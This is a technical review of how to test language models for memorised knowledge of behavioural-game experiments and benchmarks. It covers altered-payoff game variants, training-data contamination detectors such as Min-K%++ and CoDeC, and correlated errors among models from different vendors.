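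Each type of game has four versions. C0 is the canonical game. C1 has a new story and new labels for the actions but the same payoffs. C2 changes the wording and shifts the numbers. C3 changes the payoffs so that the result reported for people is no longer the profitable one.

| Game | Canonical rule | Rule in C3 | What a player relying on recall might do in C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting always pays more in a single round | Cooperating always pays more | Defect, especially in the last round |
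| Ultimatum game | A rejected offer pays nothing | The responder gets 40 points for rejecting | Reject only offers below about a third |
| 11–20 game | Bonus for asking for one less than the other player | Bonus for asking for more instead of less | Ask for about 17 |
| Naming game | Matching names earn points | Different names earn points | Settle on one name |

Bin Tareaf also asked each model, outside the game, whether it could name the experiment from its instructions. Recognition did not predict any of the behaviour the study measured. With twelve models, seven of them from Alibaba's Qwen series, the study could have missed a moderate link. Still, the result is a reason not to use a recognition question to decide which models' choices to trust. A model's choices may not reflect an experiment's findings even when it can name the experiment, and it may follow a familiar pattern that it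 cannot name.

### Forty points for a rejection

Flint Ashery and colleagues avoided the ultimatum game because models could recall the existing literature on it. In their informal tests in early 2024, most models' responses attributed their choices in the game to that literature. Changing the payoffs, as in Bin Tareaf's version, can test for recall without relying on a model's own explanation.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and the other accepts or rejects. Rejection normally leaves both with nothing, so a responder who wants only points should accept any positive offer. People often reject low offers, and their threshold is usually estimated at about a third of the total. If rejection instead gives the responder 40 points, a responder who wants only points should reject offers below 40, accept offers above 40, and be indifferent at exactly 40.

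A responder that applies the human threshold from its training data and one that compares the payoffs will make the same choice on most offers, such as rejecting 20 points and accepting 50. Their choices differ only between roughly 30 and 40. In the first version of the test, the proposer was the same model as the responder, and seven of nine models never received an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave responders a fixed schedule of 10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50 points, with 20 games for each offer under both sets of payoffs.

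An overall score would still have been misleading. Under the study's general rule, a model follows the payoffs if at least 70% of its choices fit them. A responder that only recalled the human threshold, rejecting offers up to 30 and accepting the rest, would make mistakes only at 33 and 37. It would pass with seven suitable choices out of nine, or 78%. A responder that rejected every offer would get the same score while ignoring the payoffs. The offer at which a model switches from rejecting to accepting is more informative.

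Only one of the twelve models set its acceptance threshold where the payoffs required. R1-Distill, a small model trained to reason before it answers, rejected offers from 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted 40 and above. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold from 25 to 33, which was not far enough, and Qwen2.5-7B raised its threshold from 33 to 40. Two models moved their thresholds in the wrong direction, Qwen2.5-14B from 33 to 10 and Mistral 7B from 50 to 45. Three others did not change theirs.

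Bin Tareaf counts Qwen2.5-7B as having moved only part of the way, which seems harsh. The thresholds appear to be the highest offers that a model usually rejected, and a model loses nothing by rejecting an offer of 40 when rejection also pays 40. If so, the difference between Qwen2.5-7B and R1-Distill would be how consistently they kept to their thresholds, and the count of one in twelve depends on how strictly one judges that consistency.

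Qwen3-32B came closest to the pattern expected from recall. It had no threshold in the canonical game. When rejection paid 40, it rejected offers up to 30 and accepted offers of 33 and 37, giving up 7 and 3 points respectively. Bin Tareaf regards this as the clearest case of a memorised boundary, since 30 is close to the human value. But a model that had memorised the human threshold should have shown it in the canonical game, where the experiment is easiest to recognise. A rough calculation that stopped short of 40 could also produce a threshold of 30.

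The remaining three models showed no clear threshold. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, even 10 points when refusing would have given it 40. Phi-3 and Llama 3.1 rejected offers too rarely and erratically to reveal one. As with GPT-4 in the 11–20 game, these models' choices followed neither the payoffs nor the human results, so failure to calculate is not evidence of recall.

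The prisoner's dilemma provides a clearer sign of remembered behaviour. In the standard game, players have a reason to defect in the last round because nobody can punish them afterwards. The C3 version removes that reason by making cooperation earn a player more in every round. Qwen3-32B still defected in 32% of final rounds, after cooperating throughout the first nine. Three of the ten models with usable data defected in the last round of this version. A model that misread the payoffs should make mistakes in any round, so mistakes confined to the last round fit better with a habit learned from accounts of the standard game.

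Qwen3-32B also came closest to people in the 11–20 game. Within the Qwen3 series, the distance between the model's choices and the published human ones fell from 0.637 for the smallest model to 0.062 for Qwen3-32B, where 0 means identical distributions. Bin Tareaf describes this as an improvement in strategic depth. But larger models also tend to memorize more of their training data, and the human distribution has been public since 2012, so a match with the human data in the canonical game could reflect either strategic depth or memorization.

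### A control that changed the explanation

In Bin Tareaf's naming game, six models at first reached a convention after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the program could register one. Detailed records survived for five of them, and in each of their first 20 interactions both agents chose the first name in the list. An agent choosing at random would have picked that name one time in ten. A classical simulation, in which simple agents start without preferences, needed a median of 2,076 interactions to reach a convention. Bin Tareaf concluded that the models were retrieving a convention and did not need to negotiate one.

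But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable reply with the first name. Agents could therefore have matched by choosing the first name on the list. Bin Tareaf ran a control with eight models in which each agent saw the names in its own random order and the program replaced any unreadable reply with a random name.

Without a fixed name order, populations of seven of the eight models still converged in every run, but generally took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The five models whose agents had matched from the start now needed 75 to 129 interactions. They usually settled on the same name as before, so the agents shared a preference for the name itself as well as for its place in the list. Qwen2.5-7B reached a convention in only two of three runs and needed 14 to 24 times as many interactions as before. R1-Distill took about as long as before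 but switched from A to E, so the order had affected its choice.

The control overturned the first explanation. Once agents no longer had a common first item, they had to adjust to one another before they agreed. They still agreed faster than the classical agents, from twice as fast for Qwen2.5-7B to 28 times as fast for the quickest model. Bin Tareaf attributes this speed to the shared preference for certain names. Such a preference may come from pretraining and be unrelated to naming games. For example, a model could favour A because so many lists begin with it.

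Flint Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled the letters for every player at every interaction, so the flaw in SILICA's first version does not affect their results. They had also left A out of their main list of ten letters. Unlike SILICA's fixed list, their design could separate an initial preference for a letter from a bias that developed during play. Testing models from more vendors would not have exposed the flaw in the fixed-list experiment, since they could all have followed the order of the list.

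Bin Tareaf rates convention formation as the study's only robust finding, partly because it did not reverse in C3, where agents earn points for choosing different names. But that result also suggests recall, since an agent following the payoffs should have stopped matching once matching lost it points, while an agent with a strong preference for one name, or a habit of coordinating, would have continued. Convention formation may be robust because it depends so little on the incentives.

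### Differences between models

SILICA found that average cooperation in the canonical prisoner's dilemma ranged from 0.00 for Qwen3-4B to 1.00 for five other models. No model fell within the range of 0.20 to 0.50 reported in studies of people. Qwen3-8B, from the same release series as Qwen3-4B, always cooperated. Qwen1.5-7B cooperated in 7% of rounds and the later Qwen2.5-7B in all of them. An evaluator who picked one model from each vendor could therefore mistake differences between sizes or versions for differences between vendors.

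Language models still differ widely in how often they cooperate when the prisoner's dilemma is disguised. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) presented the game to five small open models as a choice between blue and yellow. With a fixed partner, the models' cooperation rates ranged from 28% to 100%. People cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed. None of the models showed a drop of that size, and two cooperated more when partners changed.

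The literature contains enough conflicting advice that different choices could all reflect text in a model's training data. This weakens one argument in the reply to Barrie and Törnberg, which cites *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) as evidence that recall does not explain how models play. In that study, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people do, while Llama 3 exploited its opponent unless the opponent always cooperated. This behaviour differs from the human averages, but it could still reflect theory, popular accounts of cooperation or advice about winning.

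Small changes in how a game is presented can matter as much as the choice of model. When Bin Tareaf listed the two actions in the opposite order, cooperation fell by 58 points in Qwen3-14B and 40 points in Llama 3.1. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same player in different formats, such as prose and a table. The format changed cooperation by up to 76 points in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and by 1 point in another vendor's model. If two vendors' models behave differently in a test that uses only one format, the format may be the reason.

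SILICA is a poor guide to the products that most outside evaluators test, partly because all twelve of its models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. The only model trained to reason, R1-Distill, completed only part of the tests, so its success with the ultimatum game is based on little data. Bin Tareaf switched off the Qwen3 models' optional reasoning mode. Running them with it on would have shown whether reasoning before each choice was enough to change their thresholds. Bin Tareaf also worked alone, and no independent analyst checked the code, although the code and complete records are public.

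*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 larger commercial models from seven developers on 38 canonical games. The models' results were similar in coordination games but not in the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso found that the developer was the best predictor of cooperation, and attributed the similarities to pretraining and the differences to how each developer trains its models. But cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 53.7% among OpenAI's models and from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's, so knowing that a model came from one of these companies would be little help in predicting how much it cooperates.

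Models differ in whether they stop cooperating in the last round of a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models in a public-goods game, where players decide how much to pay into a shared pot. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but did not cut their contributions in a round marked as the last. Teo concludes that they retrieved a level of cooperation for the type of game and did not reason back from its end. In Affonso's games, Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine and never in round ten, the last, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round. Affonso used only canonical games, so the results cannot show whether Gemini worked out that nobody could punish it after round ten or had learned in pretraining that players defect at the end.

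## Finding out what a third-party model has seen

Changing a game can show that a model depends on the familiar version, but it can't show which texts the model was trained on. To find that out, an evaluator can study what the vendor has published or test the model for traces of particular texts.

### What vendors disclose

A vendor can search its own training data for a test and publish what it finds. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 30 models, covering results published before September 2024, and found usable information for nine. Four of the nine came with their training data, so anyone could search it for any test. For the other five, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, the developers kept the data private but published an analysis of overlap or described how they had filtered tests out. Such an analysis covers only the tests the developer chose to check, so it is little help to an evaluator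 who has written a new test.

The survey gave credit for any meaningful report with a clear method and did not judge whether the method was sound. GPT-4 received credit, although outsiders later questioned OpenAI's report of no contamination in the model's Codeforces results.

Zhang and colleagues argue that developers who publish a score on a public test should also publish how much the test overlaps with the training data, much as statisticians publish confidence intervals. The developer has the data and chooses which tests to report, so only it can make this check. The alternatives all have weaknesses. With a private test, readers have to trust one organisation's judgement that the test is sound. A new test loses its advantage when vendors train later models on newer data. Some test designers add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers filter the test out of their data, but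 people often copy test items without the marker. Zhang and colleagues concede that measuring overlap is difficult even with full access to the data.

The European Union requires a weaker form of disclosure. According to Liu and colleagues, Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They write that the rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and that older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover became possible on 2 August 2026. A summary could show that a vendor used GitHub or a large web crawl, but probably not whether the data included a particular walkthrough.

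Organisations that publish test results rarely report much about contamination either. Angulo and colleagues had two outside coders read 41 documents, including developers' reports on their own models, papers introducing new tests, and third-party evaluations. In each document, the coders took the first capability score in the main text and recorded how fully the document addressed each of the five types of contamination. None of the 38 documents that qualified addressed all five types. Only 5% of them fully described a control for direct contamination, and none did so for derivative contamination, where a test's source material is in the training data.

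The two coders often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored between 0.00 and 0.35 on the eight things they recorded, with a median of 0.21. When one coder repeated five documents, the two attempts agreed at 0.84. Some of the scores are low because the documents rarely reported anything. On derivative contamination, the coders gave the same answer for 79% of documents but scored 0.00, because nearly every answer was "absent" and chance would produce about as much agreement. They also chose different tests to examine in 10 of 35 documents. The individual percentages are therefore rough. The finding that no document addressed all five types is more reliable, because it requires each document to lack only one type.

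### Traces in token probabilities

If a vendor doesn't disclose its model's training data, the evaluator has to infer exposure from the model's output. Pretraining raises the probability that a model assigns to its training texts, so an unusually high probability may indicate exposure. But a model also assigns high probability to common phrases in texts it has never seen. The Min-K% method uses only a text's least probable tokens, on the theory that a text from the training data should contain few tokens with very low probability.

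Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, improved this method by comparing each token with the alternatives at the same point in the text. For a token x_t that follows the text x_<t,

score = (log p(x_t | x_<t) − μ) / σ

Here p is the probability that the model assigns to the token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability of a next token sampled from the model's own distribution. The evaluator averages the scores of the lowest-scoring k% of tokens in the text. A high average suggests that the text was in the training data.

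The adjustment can give different scores to tokens that Min-K% would treat alike. For example, a token might have a probability of 0.2 in two different texts. In the first, eight other tokens have a probability of 0.1 each. Using natural logarithms, log p is −1.61, μ is −2.16 and σ is 0.28, which gives a score of about 2. In the second, one other token has a probability of 0.8, so μ is −0.50, σ is 0.55 and the score is about −2. The token is the most probable choice only in the first text, and Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that this is typical of text that a model has trained on.

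The calculation needs the probabilities of all possible next tokens. An evaluator can get these from downloadable weights, but vendors' interfaces often provide few or none.

Researchers usually measure a detector's accuracy by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) includes results for Min-K%++ on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. On the largest model, its AUC was 81.5% for code from GitHub, 60.3% for Wikipedia and 54.2% for general web pages. Walkthroughs and fan transcripts are mostly web pages, where Min-K%++ did little better than guessing.

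Some published results look much better, but the way researchers choose the unseen texts can inflate them. WikiMIA, a popular collection, compares Wikipedia passages from before a model's cut-off date with passages about later events. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, points out that the two groups also differ in topic and style. Earlier researchers had separated them well with a classifier that never used the language model. Braun reports that detectors based on token probabilities perform close to chance on pretraining data when the seen and unseen texts are comparable.

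An evaluator who has the weights can also look for traces of exposure in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, but may still fail to detect it. Braun tried this on Pythia models and on models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, and found no reliable sign of contamination in either. One result looked significant, with a p-value of 0.0075, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the uncertainty in a correction the method depends on.

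### Predictions with and without examples

Combining weak signals from many items works better than judging each text separately. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CoDeC. It measures the average log probability that a model assigns to the tokens of a test item, then measures it again with another item from the same test placed in front. If the test is unfamiliar, the extra item shows the model the test's style and format, and the predictions usually improve. If the model has memorised the test, the extra item adds little and can disrupt recall, so the predictions often get worse. The contamination score is the percentage of items whose predictions get worse.

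Across 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated whole datasets the models had trained on from datasets they had not, with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K%. About 100 items were enough for a stable score. The unseen datasets all appeared after the models' training, so Braun's objection about dates also applies. However, CoDeC compares each item with itself, which should remove some of the difference in style.

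Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some scored as high as 60%, for example because their items varied so much that adding another did not help the model. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend treating scores above 80% as a warning and comparing several models on the same dataset. Comparing different vendors' models is useful because one that scores far above the others may have had exposure that they did not. If every vendor's data included the test, however, all the scores would be high, and an evaluator might conclude that the method worked poorly on that dataset.

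A high CoDeC score also doesn't prove that the model trained on the test itself. When Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MMLU questions, CoDeC gave a high score to MMLU questions the model had not seen. It apparently detects familiarity with a kind of item as well as particular items. If so, replacing the suspect questions with new ones of the same kind would not solve the problem.

### Auditing through a vendor's interface

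CoDeC needs token probabilities, which rules out many commercial models. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) developed a version that needs only the model's output. They give the model the opening of a document and check whether the next token it produces matches the real one. They then repeat the check with passages from three similar documents placed in front. The added passages correct the model's prediction at some positions and spoil it at others.

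They illustrate the difference with two patent texts and a small Pythia model. On the one from the model's training data, the added passages corrected 2 predictions and spoiled 11. On the other, from 2025, which the model could not have seen, they corrected 10 and spoiled 1.

Only about a tenth of positions change, so checking every token would waste most of the queries. Lau and colleagues check 16 positions per document, choosing tokens that appear in the same order in the document and the added passages. With 100 documents and two queries per position, an audit takes at most 3,200 calls to the vendor's interface.

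The method reached an AUC of 95.2% on 11 base models (pretrained but not trained as assistants) with known training data. CoDeC reached 96.1% in the same comparison. Three earlier methods that also need only a model's output reached between 56.2% and 73.2%. Training the models as assistants made little difference in most cases, though the AUC for OLMo 7B fell from 91.0% to 85.9%.

The results on five commercial models were much less useful. The method requires an interface that lets the caller write the start of a reply for the model to continue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 accepted such openings, but in 93% of replies without added passages, they responded as an assistant instead of continuing the document. The expected token appeared at only about 1% of positions, so Lau and colleagues consider those two audits unreliable.

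Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed no clear difference between material they had probably seen and datasets from 2026 used as controls. Two of these models have no published cut-off date, so they may have trained on some of the controls. Lau and colleagues also had to query Kimi at a temperature above 0, which added randomness to its answers.

On all five models, MMLU scored no higher than the controls. MMLU has been public for years and is one of the most widely used tests, so it is very likely that at least one vendor's data included some of it. Lau and colleagues suggest that strong models already predict familiar material so well that adding passages barely changes their predictions. If so, the method will become less sensitive as models improve. On newer models, some vendors have also stopped letting callers write the beginning of a reply.

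### Leaks that leave little trace

Vendors now put much more effort into training after pretraining, and test problems that leak into that stage can be harder to detect. In *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) added half the problems from two mathematics competitions to the reinforcement learning data of open models, then checked whether detectors could tell those problems from the other half. Existing methods, including Min-K%++, performed close to chance.

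Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers in the model's own words, so unlike pretraining, it need not make any particular text more probable. Tao and colleagues propose a different check. They ask the model for a solution and then for a different one, and compare how uncertain the model is at each token in the two. A model trained on a problem tends to follow the same line of reasoning even when asked for a different solution. This check improved the AUC by up to 30%, but it requires information about token probabilities.

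*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* found that most of the ten detectors it tested performed near chance on contaminated reasoning models.

Translation can also hide a leak. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions, then tested them on the English originals. All four improved, and Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0%. Yet Min-K%++ had an AUC between 33% and 44% on MMLU, so it did not detect that the models had trained on the questions. A vendor that searched the training data for the English questions would also have found nothing. The comparison models did not train on an equal number of other Arabic questions, so some of the improvement may have come from general practice.

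Abbas and colleagues also measured how often a model gave the same answer to a question in English, Arabic and French, a test that requires no access to probabilities. For Qwen3-1.7B, the rate of matching answers rose from 9% with no exposure to 80% when half the translated questions were in its training data. The rate changed only modestly for Mistral, which improved the most on the English test. Abbas and colleagues do not treat consistency as proof of exposure, because a model may also answer consistently if it knows the subject or responds to the prompt in a fixed way.

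### Choosing items that no tested model has seen

An evaluator who compares models from several vendors needs one set of test items that none of the models saw in training. Each added vendor leaves fewer such items, and the evaluator has to find them without seeing the training data. Liu and colleagues propose Joint Envelope Conformal Selection, a method that limits the expected share of contaminated items among those it selects.

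The evaluator first applies a detector such as Min-K%++ to the candidate items. The same detector scores a calibration set of items that are known to be in every model's training data. For each candidate and each model,

p-value = (1 + number of calibration items that score no higher than the candidate) / (number of calibration items + 1)

A candidate item that scores below all but one of 99 calibration items has a p-value of 2/100, or 0.02. It looks less familiar to the model than almost all of the calibration items, which the model is known to have seen, and this is evidence that the model did not train on the candidate.

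The method treats an item as seen by the model unless there is evidence against it. If the model did train on the candidate, the candidate is one more seen item and is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that its p-value is 0.02 or less is at most 2%. This holds only if the calibration items resemble the contaminated candidates in everything else that affects the score, such as topic and length.

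To judge all the models together, the evaluator takes the largest of the item's p-values. Suppose that at least one model, A, has seen the item. The largest p-value can be 0.02 or less only if A's is too, and the chance of that is at most 2%. The same reasoning holds for any threshold, any number of models, and any relationship between their exposures. A small maximum is therefore valid evidence that no tested model has seen the item.

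The evaluator then uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical rule, to decide how many items to keep. The evaluator sorts the n candidates by their largest p-value, in ascending order, and finds the last position r at which that value is no more than αr/n, where α is the highest share of contaminated items that the evaluator will accept on average. Every item up to that position is kept.

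An evaluator can make a separate list of clean items for each model and then combine the lists. Liu and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with four models and 840 candidate items. Each model had a 30% chance of having seen any given item, so about 24% of the items were clean for all four. They aimed for at most 10% contaminated items in the final selection.

| Way of selecting items | Share contaminated |
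|---|---|
| Any item on at least one model's list (union) | 0.763 |
| Only items on every model's list (intersection) | 0.366 |
| Joint Envelope Conformal Selection | 0.038 |

The union of the four models' lists did no better than choosing items at random, since about 76% of the whole pool was contaminated. An item that three models had seen could still enter the union if it was on the fourth model's list.

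A rough calculation explains why the intersection failed. Each model had seen about 252 items and not seen 588. A list of all 588 unseen items and 65 seen ones would meet the 10% target for that model, but it would include about a quarter of the items the model had seen. About 346 items had been seen by exactly one model, and only that model's list was likely to exclude them. If a quarter of them stayed on that list, the intersection would contain about 90 contaminated items, plus a few that several models had seen. Only about 202 items were clean for all four models, so about a third of the intersection would be contaminated.

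Taking the largest p-value avoids this problem but misses many clean items. If all four models have seen an item and their p-values are independent, the chance that all four are 0.1 or less is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, which is far stricter than the intended 1 in 10. The "envelope" in the method's name is a correction for this. It uses the high values, which come mostly from contaminated items, to estimate how the largest p-values of contaminated items are distributed, and rescales all the values accordingly. In one test on real text, this raised the share of clean items that the method found from 9.4% to 44.7%. The correction relies on further assumptions about how the p-values behave, and its guarantee holds only as the number of candidates becomes large.

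The method kept contamination below the target in Liu and colleagues' main tests on real text, including one with models from eight families. But in those tests the models had seen the contaminated items in several passes of fine-tuning, which leaves a stronger trace than one appearance in pretraining. Even with that stronger trace, the method identified only 0.3% of the clean items in a test with Pythia models, WikiMIA passages, Min-K%++ and a 10% target. An evaluator might therefore end up with too few items for a useful test.

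The method is also hard to apply to commercial models. The detectors that Liu and colleagues used need token probabilities, and the evaluator needs calibration items that every model has definitely seen. About 100 such items were enough in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They suggest using the practice questions that accompany public tests, since OpenAI has acknowledged training GPT-4 on those for MATH and GSM8K, or sources that vendors name, such as Wikipedia. They expect the EU's required summaries to make suitable items easier to find.

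These sources may be a poor match for a test based on games. The style of a Wikipedia article alone may make its tokens easier to predict than those of a puzzle description. The puzzles would then look unseen even if the models had trained on them. Even if a vendor used a web crawl, its model may not have seen a particular page, because the vendor may have filtered it out. The method also checks only for exact items, so a model's training data may still contain a paraphrase or translation of an item that passes.

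### What stays unknown about a closed model

Angulo and colleagues note that anyone can check for distributional contamination by altering test items, and for acquired contamination by reading the records of the test runs. Checking for the other three types often requires the training data or a verified cut-off date, which only the vendor may have. Angulo and colleagues therefore accept "unknown" as an answer on their disclosure form and ask for the reason, which may be that an outsider has no way to find out, that the evaluator hasn't checked, or that someone is withholding the answer.

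Finding no exposure is weak evidence that a model has not seen a dataset, and it is weaker the more often the detector misses real exposure. Lau and colleagues set several detectors to flag 5% of unseen datasets, and found that Min-K% caught 13% of the seen ones, CoDeC 70% and their own method 89%. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 44% probability of exposure, as in the earlier calculation with invented numbers. If the detector flags nothing, that probability falls to 42% with Min-K%, 20% with CoDeC and 8% with Lau and colleagues' method.

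Those detection rates come from open base models. If a detector flags seen and unseen material equally often on a commercial model, a negative result leaves the probability at 44%. The evaluator also cannot measure the detector's accuracy on that model, because that requires some examples the model is known to have seen and some it is known not to have seen.

An evaluator can test whether a model has seen a text only if the evaluator has that text. The model may have learned a game from a forum thread, a video transcript or a translated guide that the evaluator has never come across. Finding no sign that it has seen the published rules or one popular walkthrough would not rule out these other sources.

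Detecting that a model has seen a test item does not show how much the exposure changed its score. Braun cites earlier research showing that a model can memorise an item without using it to answer. To measure the effect, the evaluator still has to compare the model's scores on the familiar test and a changed one.

An evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by including a model whose developer publishes its training data, such as OLMo, and searching that data for the game's name, rules and walkthroughs. If the search finds nothing relevant and the model succeeds, that is good evidence that at least one model can do the task without having read about it. If the model fails, it may be less capable than the commercial models, whose training data remain unknown.

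## How alike models from different vendors are

Researchers cannot compare most vendors' training data directly, so they have mostly measured how often different models make the same mistakes. Models from different vendors share far more mistakes than chance would produce, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from training on the same texts.

### Where the overlap comes from

Developers and test designers often take text from the same few websites. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) searched the Pile, a public text collection used to pretrain several models, for sentences from two speech-recognition tests. In one test, Common Voice, volunteers read out sentences, many of them from Wikipedia. Of its 32,796 English evaluation sentences, 10,388 appeared word for word in Wikipedia articles in the Pile. The true number is probably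 higher, because the search missed sentences with small changes in wording. The other test, LibriSpeech, uses audiobooks of works on Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. The Pile included the books that contain 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 evaluation sentences.

Developers could have trained on the same test sentences even if they never exchanged data and nobody leaked a test. Tseng and colleagues name four other pretraining collections that include Gutenberg books (ROOTS, RedPajama, Dolma and TxT360), and the first three also contain Wikipedia. Meta also trained its first Llama model on Gutenberg books, using each about twice. In the earlier calculation, c was the probability of such a shared source. A popular walkthrough could spread in the same way, though this search covered only speech tests.

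Public tests often come with practice questions, which are another common source of training data. Liu and colleagues, who devised the method for choosing items that no tested model has seen, write that developers routinely mix such questions into their training data. This gives models from different vendors practice in the same formats. When writing prompts for the panel of nine models, Kohli chose the answer labels that public datasets use, because the models would already have learned them.

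A model can also learn from another vendor's model. Wang and Heckel's comparison included versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reasoning written by Claude Opus 4.5. A model trained this way may pick up facts and mistakes from texts that its developer never collected, so a search of the developer's pretraining data would not find the source. Web pages written with a chatbot's help could unintentionally have the same effect. Most vendors disclose too little for outsiders to know how many commercial models have learned from another vendor's model.

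### Agreement on wrong answers

Accurate models agree with each other simply because they are usually right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It uses published answers to multiple-choice questions from more than 350 models. The data cover 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a collection of tests run by Stanford University, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models.

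On HELM, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance. All pairs on Hugging Face and 97.5% of those on HELM agreed more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues then estimated how much a pair's characteristics affected its agreement. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 percentage points for models of the same accuracy. On Hugging Face it added 6.6 points, and sharing a base architecture (the basic design of the network) added another 7.6. They could not separate these two effects on HELM because many of its models' developers do not disclose the architecture.

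More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on an estimated 60.2% of the questions they both get wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, the rate would be 73.7%, an increase about six times the effect of sharing a company. On Hugging Face, the same change in accuracy adds only 5 points, less than sharing a company or an architecture does. An evaluator who picks each vendor's best model may therefore get models that are more alike than a random selection.

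Two models on HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Both were wrong on about 22% of the test, or roughly 3,100 questions, so they gave different wrong answers to only about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3.2 vision model and the related text-only Llama 3.1 agreed on 97% of their shared errors. An evaluator who counted the Google and Writer models as two vendors would have tested almost the same model twice.

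Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés suited 30 jobs. They simulated a market in which each of 20 firms used one of the models and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. This suggests that the models' judgements were similar, but not necessarily wrong, since some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job.

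### Nine models worth about two

The effective number of 2.18 for Kohli's panel follows from the correlation between its members' errors. The nine models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. Across the 36 pairs of models, the average error correlation was 0.391, so

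effective number = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18

The limit for a larger panel with the same correlation is 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Very little of the correlation came from models sharing a vendor. The correlation was 0.437 between the panel's two OpenAI models and 0.435 between its two Meta models, while pairs from different vendors averaged 0.389. The difference between the same-vendor and different-vendor averages, 0.047, is a rough estimate because there were only two same-vendor pairs. The three most correlated pairs were all from different vendors: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.603), GPT-4o and Claude (0.588), and Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3 (0.564).

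Kohli also tried keeping only the most accurate model from each family, as a careful evaluator might. The effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93, which implies that the average correlation rose to about 0.44. Kohli attributes the drop to the best models tending to fail on the same hard items, which fits the effect of accuracy on HELM.

The correlation between the models' errors stayed between 0.391 and 0.399 when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the models' answers more random. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456. In a different task, choosing the better of two replies, it was 0.440. The correlation in that task was 0.109 higher between models from the same family than between models from different families, so how much the vendor matters may vary with the task.

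### When changing vendors helps

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from using several model families. It used language models to check statements about products, such as whether a listing supports the claim that a laptop stand is silver. It gave one model from each of seven families three different prompts, making 21 judges. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges using the same model with different prompts, and 0.34 between judges from different families.

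The average over all pairs of judges was 0.36, which makes the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. By the same formula, seven judges from different families would be equivalent to 2.3, so the other 14 added very little. Three families with one prompt each were also more accurate, averaging 91.8% compared with 89.9% for one family with three prompts.

These correlations may miss some shared errors because of how Scarinci and colleagues decided which answers were correct. A program had given every item a label in advance. If most of the judges agreed with that label, the researchers accepted it without further review, which happened for 89% of items. If the label and the majority were both wrong, the judges who shared the mistake were counted as correct. An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and found that 12 were clearly wrong.

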